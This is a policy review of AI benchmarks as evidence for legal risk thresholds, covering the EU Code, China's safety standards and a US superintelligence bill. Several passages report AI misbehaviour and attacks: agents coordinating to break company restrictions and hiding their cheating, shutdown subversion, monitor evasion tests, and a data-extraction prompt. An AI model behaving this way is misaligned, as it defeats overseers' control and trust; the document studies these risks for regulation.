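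Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. An appendix lists possible sources of risk, including 14 capabilities (such as long-term planning) and 10 propensities, or behavioural tendencies (such as discriminatory bias).

The Code sets three standards for a rigorous evaluation. Internal validity means that the result is as accurate as possible within the test, which may require large samples, repeated runs and keeping test questions out of the training data. External validity means that the result is a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The invented 200-question science test could be internally valid and reproducible, but a model's answers about gas pressure would be a poor guide to whether it could help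 build a weapon.

Testing also requires adequate elicitation. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being assessed, and must give it at least the tools that ordinary users are likely to provide. One attempt without software tools is not enough to assess misuse by a professional hacking group. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this requirement with what companies report. Its examples include flexible limits on text length in cyber tests and five attempts per question in CBRN tests.

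The Code lists benchmarks alongside other methods, such as red-teaming and uplift studies, and also requires open-ended testing. Benchmarks have a larger role in one exemption. A provider can skip some duties, including the use of outside evaluators, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The provider must also have no reason to expect new ways of causing harm, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. Lower capability is reasonable evidence of lower risk when the two models are otherwise alike.

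### How much do popular benchmarks cover?

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared the Code's lists of capabilities and propensities with the questions in widely used benchmarks. They reviewed the public documents of five large AI developers and chose six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. The largest was MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The others included BBQ, which tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

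Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities that each one tested. A question could receive several labels. The researchers then tried three language models on the same task and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels best matched the experts'. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Gemini scored 0.75 on capabilities and 0.82 on propensities, and the researchers then used it to label the whole collection.

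On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of questions tested the tendency to "hallucinate", or present false information as fact, and 31.2% tested unreliable performance. Three capabilities had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automating AI research. Prandi and colleagues also grouped the labels under the Code's four risks.

| Risk | Questions counted towards it | Share of all questions | Questions on a closely related capability |
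|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading human oversight |

The 88.2% figure for manipulation greatly overstates the coverage. The Code doesn't specify which capabilities and propensities belong to which risk, so the researchers made their own assignments and counted every question on hallucination or bias as a question about manipulation. Only 0.3% of the collection tests whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive people. Coverage of loss of control is also overstated, because 813 of its 844 questions are labelled "misalignment", and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

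Part of the gap comes from the choice of benchmarks. According to the researchers' own survey, OpenAI and Anthropic use SecureBio's biosecurity tests, but these are not among the six benchmarks. The study also leaves out coding benchmarks, although coding skill is useful in a cyberattack. Its lists contain 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, one fewer of each than the final Code.

The study's question count is also misleading. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, but the study's figure is 115,700. That matches the full public download, which includes 99,842 training questions taken from other sources. These training questions don't count towards a model's MMLU score, but they make up about half of the study's whole collection.

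The check against human experts shows little about the rarest categories. Only 17 of the 194,955 questions concern CBRN, so a sample of 597 would probably contain none, and the agreement scores don't show whether Gemini can recognise one. Prandi and colleagues reply that the gaps are too large for labelling errors to explain. That seems right for the main conclusion, though not for the exact percentages. Exam questions can't show whether a model can copy itself to another server, no matter how anyone labels them.

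### Do specialised benchmarks fill the gaps?

Cyber offence has the best benchmark coverage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. It rejected the others, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model to grade the answers. Cybench has 40 competition-style hacking exercises in areas such as cryptography and web security. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities that a model must detect, exploit or patch. Both are much closer to an actual attack than MMLU's 29 questions on the subject, but neither tests social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into giving access.

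Tests for the other risks are less developed. Vanschoren describes AILuminate, an open benchmark from the industry group MLCommons that covers 12 types of hazard, including CBRN. It measures whether a model resists dangerous requests, not what the model knows. OpenAI's MakeMePay tests manipulation by having one AI try to persuade another to hand over money. A high score would be weak evidence that the model could persuade people, which is a problem of external validity.

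For loss of control, the main example is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It measures how much a model can do alone, but not whether the model would resist being shut down.

Tests also exist for the three capabilities for which *Bench-2-CoP* found no questions. MLE-bench, which is part of Hobbhahn and colleagues' basket, covers some of the work of AI research. RepliBench, from the UK AI Security Institute, tests the component skills of self-replication, such as obtaining computing resources. SHADE-Arena tests whether an agent can complete a hidden harmful task without a monitor noticing. All three predate *Bench-2-CoP*, which appeared in August 2025, so its zero counts apply only to the six benchmarks it studied. But a test of component skills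 doesn't show whether a model could combine them outside the test, or would try to.

### When safety scores mostly measure capability

A benchmark can also be labelled a safety benchmark while measuring little beyond general capability. In 2024, Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with a combined capability score. As Prandi and colleagues summarise the result, general capability and scale often explained high safety scores better than any deliberate safety feature did. Ren and colleagues called the problem "safetywashing", because a company can present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety.

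In *Bench-2-CoP*, MMLU supplied more than 80% of the questions labelled as tests of hallucination, because the labelling counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Under this labelling, a model that knows more facts will automatically appear safer.

Suppose three models each answer 100 factual questions:

| Model | Correct answers | False answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
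| A | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| C | 90 | 10 | 0 |

Models B and C make the same number of false statements, but C bluffs on every question it can't answer, while B bluffs on only a quarter of those it can't answer. To measure the tendency to bluff, a tester would have to look only at the questions each model can't answer, and on that measure C is no better than A.

The objection is weaker against tests of dangerous capabilities. More capable models should do better at hacking exercises, and they have. Murray and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in 2025. A regulator can still learn something about hacking from such a benchmark that a science test doesn't show. But if the benchmark ranks models in nearly the same order as the general basket, it does little to help decide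 which ones to classify.

### Classifying models by capability and safety together

Vanschoren proposes classifying models under the AI Act using both capability benchmarks, which would identify models that could have large effects, and safety benchmarks, which would identify models that show harmful tendencies or are easy to misuse.

To limit the cost, testing would have two tiers. In tier 1, every general-purpose model would take relatively cheap capability tests and short tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models below a minimum capability level would normally need no further testing, unless they raised red flags or had a use in a sensitive area such as medical diagnosis. In tier 2, the remaining models would take more demanding tests for specific risks, including CBRN and cyber offence. A group of experts from several fields would set the minimum level.

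The proposal doesn't make clear how capability and safety results would combine. Suppose a leading model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and a much weaker one refuses 60%. Neither would qualify if classification required both high capability and harmful tendencies, but both might if either were enough. Only the second rule fits the Commission's reading of Article 51, under which safeguards can't take a highly capable model out of the category. The Commission could still use safety benchmarks to designate weaker models under Annex XIII.

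The tiers also make it harder to find the weaker models that motivate the proposal. The downloadable model with unusual knowledge of virology might fall below the minimum level in tier 1 and so never reach the CBRN tests in tier 2, because the only risks tested in tier 1 are manipulation and loss of control. Adding a short test of biology and hacking to tier 1 would reduce this problem, at some extra cost for every provider.

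Vanschoren acknowledges that safety benchmarks are immature. Many cover only narrow topics, some use unreliable questions written by AI models, and there are few common standards. Safety benchmarks can still reveal problems. For example, many models failed more than 10% of the AILuminate tests. But the study recommends combining benchmarks with red-teaming and revising them regularly, probably every six months. For now, a poor result on a safety benchmark seems a better reason to investigate a model than to classify it automatically.

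### Should the number of users count?

A model's effect on society also depends on how many people use it. Suppose a model gives slanted answers about an election and changes the vote of one user in every 1,000. It changes five votes if it has 5,000 users and 50,000 votes if it has 50 million, but its score on a test of political bias is the same in both cases.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, propose measuring a model's reach, which they define as the number of people who interact with it directly. This would include people who type questions into a chatbot but not people who only read an article written by AI. They are mainly concerned with misinformation and with political, social and cultural bias, which they consider less severe than a catastrophic attack but almost certainly already occurring.

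Each large provider would report how many users sent more than a minimum number of requests to each model in a given period, such as a month. For people without an account, it would count IP addresses. The regulator would add up the reports for each model and compare the total with a threshold. Röttger and colleagues don't set the threshold, but they expect it to be in the millions.

Counting users gets harder when one company builds an app on another company's model. If the app has two million users, the model's provider may see only one customer. The proposal would therefore require the app's operator to report its user count too. Some people would be counted more than once, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible. They reject public figures such as downloads and search traffic because these don't show how many people use a model. Surveys wouldn't work well either,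 since users often don't know which version they are using.

Annex XIII already includes reach as a criterion, with a presumption at 10,000 business users. A threshold based on reach alone would be harder to reconcile with the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Röttger and colleagues stress that bias can cause harm at scale even if a model is far from the frontier. This strengthens the policy case for regulating widely used models but weakens the legal case under the existing definition. Röttger and colleagues also leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to require monthly user counts.

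Such a threshold would probably also bring in more companies. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter say they wrote it for only about 5 to 15 providers. They ask the Commission to explore capability-based thresholds so that the rules continue to cover only the most advanced models.

### From a test score to an amount of harm

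The Code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate". A benchmark score provides neither estimate, so signatories need a way to connect the score to events outside the test.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method for doing this. Researchers choose a scenario, such as ransomware attacks on small companies, and estimate the damage without AI. They then ask experts how each part of the estimate would change if attackers had an AI model with a particular benchmark result. For cyberattacks, the calculation is:

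**Expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack**

The following figures are invented to show how the calculation works.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups attempting the attack | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 | × 1.5 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 5% | 8% | × 1.6 |
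| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $250,000 | × 1.25 |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$10 million** | **$36 million** | **× 3.6** |

An attack's chance of success is the product of its chances at each step, as in the seven-step biological attack that Qureshi and colleagues describe. Without AI, ransomware attackers might have a 40% chance of getting into a network, a 50% chance of running their software once inside, and a 25% chance of then encrypting enough files to demand a ransom, which gives a 5% chance overall. If AI raises the chance of getting in to 50% and the chance of running the software to 64%, the overall chance rises to 8%, even though the last step is no easier.

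The expected damage more than triples, even though no factor in the table rises by more than 60%. A company that looked at each change separately could easily underestimate the total.

Errors multiply in the same way. Suppose the experts are 90% confident that each of the four figures with AI is within a factor of two of the truth. If their errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the expected damage extends by a factor of 2^√4, or four, in each direction. The estimate of $36 million then has a range of $9 million to $144 million. The lower end is below the $10 million expected without AI, so the experts couldn't be sure that the model increases the damage. A regulator with a limit of $50 million couldn't tell whether the expected damage exceeds it.

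If all four figures were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the total would be wrong by a factor of 16. This could happen because an expert who overestimates the number of attackers may also overestimate the damage. Murray and colleagues allow for this in their study of cyberattacks by running thousands of simulations, each with all its figures taken from a single expert.

### What happened when experts tried it

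The study of cyberattacks covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each factor, the researchers chose either Cybench or BountyBench and ranked a selection of its tasks by difficulty. On Cybench, they judged difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve each task. They then asked what would happen if attackers had an AI model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

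The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which alone required about 50 estimates from each person. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. After discussing their reasons, they made a second set of estimates.

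The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. Their disagreement on these quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable models. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently having overlooked that estimate. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

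To cover the other scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less, but this may only be because five versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

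In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of October 2025 increased the estimated damage. A hypothetical model that could solve all the benchmark tasks increased it significantly further. Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the model, so the estimates don't show how much a company's safeguards would help. Because they had no suitable benchmark for social engineering, they used scores on hacking tasks as a proxy for the ability to deceive people.

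The numbers are still useful for finding where experts disagree. If two experts call a risk "significant", they may not notice that one expects $20 million in damage and the other $2 billion. With separate estimates for each factor, they can see whether they disagree about the number of attackers or about what the model can do. A new benchmark would help only with the disagreement about the model.

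Cyberattacks are a relatively easy case because insurers, police and security companies already collect data on them. Murray and colleagues intend the method to work for all four of the Code's main risks, but there have been few recent attacks with biological weapons from which to estimate a starting point, and there is no comparable record of people losing control of an advanced AI model. Murray and colleagues don't claim that the method works for gradual, widespread effects such as disruption of the labour market. The effects of bias that Röttger and colleagues describe are also gradual. A regulator could count a model's users but would have no established figure for harm per user by which to multiply that count.

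## Has any government set a pass mark or capability test in law?

China has set a pass mark, but it applies to an AI service's answers rather than the underlying model's capabilities. Under a national standard that took effect in November 2025, at least 90% of a service's sampled answers must be free of 31 safety risks. A US bill from September 2026 would ban AI systems with certain capabilities, but its main definitions contain no score.

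China's binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. The Measures require a security assessment but leave the details to technical documents. The first of these was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), from SAC/TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, the document sets a clear standard for the assessment in Article 17 of the Measures.

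The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), builds on that document. An online shop's catalogue entry (*Cybersecurity technology*, 2025) lists it as a "recommended" standard. The law therefore requires an assessment, but the 90% figure comes from a supporting standard.

### What a service has to pass

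The main tests are almost the same in both documents:

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for each check | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. Eight violate "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of state power or promoting terrorism, and nine are forms of discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, infringements of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

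A refusal would normally contain none of these risks, so a chatbot that refused everything could do very well on the first two tests. But it would fail the third. That test must include questions on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs" as well as gender, age and health, so a provider can't pass by blocking every politically sensitive subject.

The 2024 document requires three checks of the answers: by people, by keyword search and by a classification model (a program that sorts text into categories). The service has to reach 90% on each. The 2025 standard merges the keyword and model checks into one technical check. Its main text contains the 90% mark, but the sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix "for reference".

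### The provider writes and marks the test

Each provider builds its own question banks, updates them at least once a month and writes the criteria for judging the answers. Neither document supplies the questions. Under the SAC/TC260 document, a provider can run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it runs the assessment itself, the report needs the signatures of the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the safety assessment and the manager responsible for the legal part of that assessment. One person may sign in two of these roles.

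The provider submits the report when it files its service with the authorities. For each provision, the report states whether the service conforms, does not conform or falls outside the provision. If the service fails some provisions, the overall conclusion is that it "partially" meets the requirements. The provider can then argue that another measure is just as effective, or describe how it plans to fix the problem. The document doesn't specify how the authorities should treat a partial result, so a score of 89% wouldn't necessarily stop a filing.

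The 2025 standard has no overall grade of this kind. Under its reference method, a service complies on output safety only if it meets the 90% mark, both refusal-rate requirements and several other conditions.

Providers write their own questions, so their scores are not comparable. One company might score 98% on an easy question bank and another 91% on a hard one, even if the second company's service is safer. A provider could also train its model on the questions. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it, but does not require the provider to keep those questions out of the formal assessment.

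Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud also helped to draft both documents, and DeepSeek joined them for the second. This probably made the tests more practical, but it gave the companies a say in how strict the tests would be.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated both documents, says in its introduction to the 2025 standard that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China. The introduction gives no figures on how many services fail or how often officials repeat a provider's test.

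### How often would chance decide the result?

Suppose a tester samples 1,000 questions and the service passes if at least 900 answers are acceptable. If each answer is independently acceptable with probability p, the chance of passing is the sum of the binomial probabilities from 900 to 1,000:

**P(pass) = Σ C(1000, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(1000 − k), for k = 900 to 1,000**

The last column below assumes two checks, as in the 2025 standard, with independent samples and the same criteria.

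| True rate of acceptable answers | Passes one check | Passes both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | Less than 1% |
| 89% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% |
| 91% | 88% | 77% |
| 92% | 99% | 98% |

With a single check, a service just below the standard would pass about one time in six, and one just above it would fail about one time in eight. A second check would catch more services below the standard but also fail more above it. Under the 2024 document's three checks, a service with a true rate of 91% would pass 67% of the time. In practice the checks differ, since a keyword search can miss a harmful answer that a human reader would catch.

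Repeated attempts have the opposite effect, and neither document limits how many samples a provider may draw. If the service with a true rate of 89% could take a single check up to five times and needed to pass only once, its chance of passing would rise from 17% to 60%.

The calculation treats the supply of questions as unlimited. If the bank contains exactly 2,000, the tester has used half of it, so chance affects the result less. A service that gives acceptable answers to 89% of the bank would then pass 9% of the time, and one at 91% would pass 95% of the time. Running all 2,000 questions would remove this sampling error, but people would have to read twice as many answers.

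A regulator could also demand a higher score as a safety margin. It would have to require 916 acceptable answers instead of 900 to keep the chance of passing below 5% for a service whose true rate is 90% or less, and more services that deserve to pass would then fail.

The refusal tests are noisier because they use only 300 questions. A service that truly refuses 94% of the questions it should refuse has about a 28% chance of reaching the required 95%.

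### What a 90% score can hide

A service can score well on average while failing every question on one subject. A 2,000-question content bank needs only 50 questions on promoting terrorism (2.5%), and a 500-question refusal bank needs only 20 (4%). A service that failed all of these questions and no others would score 97.5% on the first bank and 96% on the second, so it would probably pass both tests.

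A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but it would need a much larger test. A random sample of 1,000 questions would include only about 25 of the 50 on terrorism. If the true rate were 90%, the standard error on 25 questions would be 6 percentage points.

The score is also very weak evidence of high-impact capabilities, because a small model that knows no chemistry and a leading model that reliably refuses dangerous requests could both score 99%. Unlike the threshold in the EU's definition, the pass mark doesn't change when better models appear.

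The SAC/TC260 document does mention some of the dangers that concern EU regulators. It tells providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no test or pass mark for any of these, and the 2025 standard omits the passage.

China's example shows that a government can write a numerical test for AI, with a sample size and a pass mark, in a few pages. It is weaker evidence that such a test can sort models by risk, because the provider controls the questions and the marking.

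### A ban that depends on capabilities

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press).

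*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill summary by Sanders and Casar, gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence. The first is a system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or which someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second is a system that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".

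The first definition looks like something a benchmark could test, since researchers often compare models with people. But the summary doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or a leading expert, or how many kinds of task make a broad range. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup, which matches people on one set of games. A regulator would still have to decide which other tests to include and how much modification counts as easy.

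The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six it lists is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any one of them.

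### Can anyone measure the precursor traits?

"Could lead to" is a prediction about future technology, so no benchmark can show whether it is true. The first listed trait is more concrete, and companies already publish related figures. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

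Whether 26% meets the definition depends on what "automate" means. Anthropic's systems already qualify if automating some of the work is enough, but not if a system has to automate the whole process. The bill also sets no cut-off for "greatly accelerate". Reason cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI use in research explained most of the acceleration. Legislators could decide that doubling the pace is "great", but the bill's wording doesn't settle it.

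Whether a model exceeded a numerical limit on research acceleration would also depend on who was using it. The same model might double the pace of research at a company with thousands of chips and skilled staff, but make little difference at a university with neither. The law would need to set a standard research task or specify whose research counts.

Hacking is easier to test. Cybench and BountyBench already measure parts of it, and a regulator could set a threshold score on either. Testers could also check whether a model subverts shutdown commands, which Sanders and Casar list among the dangerous capabilities to remove, but they could easily miss rare behaviour. If a model resists shutdown in one of every 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing. The law would have to specify how much testing a developer must do before claiming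 that its system doesn't display the trait.

### Would today's systems be illegal?

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw existing frontier models. It cites the sponsors' statement, made when they announced the bill, that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities correspond to traits listed in the bill.

The sponsors argue that current AI systems are already dangerous enough to justify action, and Casar called the technology "less regulated than the average food truck". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites acknowledgements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped control and hacked other companies' systems. In the OpenAI case, more than 1,000 agents coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI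 took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for answers to an assignment and tried to hide their cheating. Sanders's office adds that AI companies had promised to stop development if they couldn't make it safe, but had taken no meaningful steps to keep those promises.

Covering current models may therefore be part of the sponsors' purpose, but this is hard to reconcile with the rest of the bill. A temporary pause on developing more advanced models adds little if the leading ones are already illegal to possess. The summary also says the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that at least some systems could stay in use after changes.

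The definitions matter more here than in China because the penalties are severe. People who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, but it can't be sure whether a model has a precursor trait until it has trained and tested the model. By then it may already have broken the ban on developing or possessing such a model. In China, by contrast, a provider whose service scores 89% before launch can retrain the model and test it again.

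## How far can a benchmark score be trusted?

A benchmark score is fairly good evidence of how a model compares with others on similar questions. It is weaker evidence of what the model can do outside the test, and a small difference in score is poor evidence that two models belong on opposite sides of a legal threshold.

Eriksson and colleagues collected most of the known reasons for caution. They started with a 2021 paper by Raji and colleagues that criticised supposedly general benchmarks. They followed its references and the later papers that cited it, then did the same for each relevant paper they found. This produced about 110 papers from 2014 to 2024, almost 55% of them from 2023 or later. Eriksson and colleagues sorted the criticisms into nine groups:

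- poor collection, labelling and documentation of test data
- weak construct validity, meaning that a test doesn't measure what its makers say it measures
- neglect of the social setting in which people use AI
- narrow coverage
- commercial and competitive pressure
- gaming of results
- selection by popularity
- saturation, as models improve faster than the tests
- risks and failures that nobody has foreseen

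This method is good for finding types of problems, but not for estimating how common they are. Eriksson and colleagues looked for papers whose main subject was criticism and generally left out those that introduced or applied a benchmark, so sound benchmarks were unlikely to appear in the review. The review doesn't represent the Commission's official position.

### A high score for the wrong reason

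Construct validity matters most for Article 51, because the law refers to capabilities and a test only records answers. Eriksson and colleagues give the example of an image model that seemed very good at recognising collapsed lungs on X-rays. In 2019 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that it was actually recognising chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Most of the X-rays labelled as collapsed lungs showed one. When the researchers removed the images with drains, the model's performance fell by more than 20%.

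Suppose 80 of the 100 patients with a collapsed lung in a benchmark already have a drain. A model that detects only drains will find 80 of the 100. In an emergency department, where doctors haven't yet treated anyone, it will find none. The 80% score accurately measures how many of the benchmark's cases the model finds, but not its ability to diagnose a collapsed lung.

Tests for language models can have similar faults. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, mention AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with large numbers. Eriksson and colleagues repeat a similar complaint about professional exams, noting that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

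Sometimes nobody has settled what a benchmark should measure. Blodgett and colleagues examined four fairness benchmarks and found that the makers had left terms such as "stereotype" undefined. The AI Act similarly doesn't list the abilities in which a model has to match the most advanced models. A regulator would have to supply that list before anyone could judge whether a benchmark measured the right abilities.

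### How common are these weaknesses?

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers from 2018 to 2024, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. They selected these from 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, using a keyword search, screening by a language model and a manual check. A team of 29 experts answered the same set of questions about each paper.

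| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78% |
| Gave a definition that is widely agreed | About 41% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random | 17% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16% |

The last row poses the most difficulty for a legal threshold, because in about five papers out of six, a reader can't tell from the published comparison whether one model beat another by more than chance.

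The other rows are harder to interpret. A contested definition isn't always the makers' fault, since people disagree about what "harmless" means. A benchmark may be valid even if its makers never wrote down the evidence. The sample consists of academic papers, so it doesn't cover tests that AI companies or government institutes developed but never presented at a conference.

### Missing records and missing subjects

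Poor documentation makes a score hard to check. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study in which Reuel and colleagues examined 24 prominent language-model benchmarks. Only four came with scripts for reproducing the results, and no more than ten had repeated runs or reported statistical significance. If a provider reported 82% and the AI Office got 77%, they would need such scripts to find out whether the models, settings or scoring differed.

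This is still a problem in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI looked at eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three to be flawed, and lacked the information to reach a verdict on the other four. The sample is small, and Epoch AI may not have chosen it to be representative.

Benchmark coverage is also uneven. Most benchmarks test text, although models increasingly handle images, sound and video. Safety tests are almost all in English, so a model could refuse dangerous requests in English but comply in some of the EU's 23 other official languages without any effect on its score.

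Some important subjects may also have no benchmark. Blagec and colleagues asked medical practitioners what they wanted AI to do and compared the answers with the available clinical benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks didn't match those needs, and none covered the tasks practitioners wanted most urgently. A regulator choosing from existing benchmarks may likewise find that most don't fit its needs and that none cover its most urgent ones.

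### How a benchmark becomes standard

A benchmark can become standard by accident. Researchers often publish a benchmark with a new model, and if the model becomes popular, other people use the same benchmark to compare their results. A standard test image in computer vision came from a 1972 issue of *Playboy*, apparently because someone walked in with a copy when researchers needed a picture.

Citations also reflect what researchers need. According to Eriksson and colleagues, Bao and colleagues argue that benchmarks useful for developing new methods are cited far more than those useful for a particular application, such as checking the fairness of risk scores in criminal courts. A regulator that chose benchmarks by citation count could therefore overlook the tests most relevant to its job.

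Hobbhahn and colleagues treat more than 100 citations as one sign that a benchmark is generally accepted. Eriksson and colleagues call reliance on such indicators "insufficient" for deciding which benchmarks to trust. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Hobbhahn and colleagues don't rely on citations alone. When a benchmark is widely used, more people look for mistakes in its answer key and there are more published scores to compare. But separate evidence is needed to show that it measures general capabilities, because popularity can't show that.

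### Failures that nobody thought to test

In 2023 Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. The model eventually began to output text from its training data, some of it sensitive, and the researchers extracted several megabytes. No existing safety test had revealed the weakness.

A larger benchmark wouldn't necessarily have helped. If a model handles 1,000 randomly chosen ordinary requests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of such requests. A service that handles a million of them a day could still have about 3,000 failures daily. The limit also applies only to the kinds of requests the tester sampled. If none of them resembles the "poem" request, the tester can't use the result to estimate how often the model fails on it, even with a sample of 100,000.

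Qi and colleagues, cited by Eriksson and colleagues, found that additional training to improve one aspect of safety can make a model worse in another. A safety score from before an update may therefore not apply to the updated model, even if the provider made the update for safety reasons.

### Right once or right every time

Models can also fail on tasks that look too easy to test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times, without tools.

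The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The stricter measure penalises a rare mistake heavily. In a family of four questions, a model might answer the first three correctly on all six tries and the last on five of six, which makes 23 of its 24 answers (96%) correct. But if a tester picks four of the six tries at the last question at random, there is a two in three chance that the wrong answer is among them, so the model's consistency score for that family is only 33%.

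The figures also show that the mistakes are concentrated in particular questions. If a model had an independent 97% chance of being right on every try, it would get 16 in a row right 61% of the time (0.97^16). The best models did far better than that. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were on questions of visual perception. A tester who knows this can examine that weak area separately.

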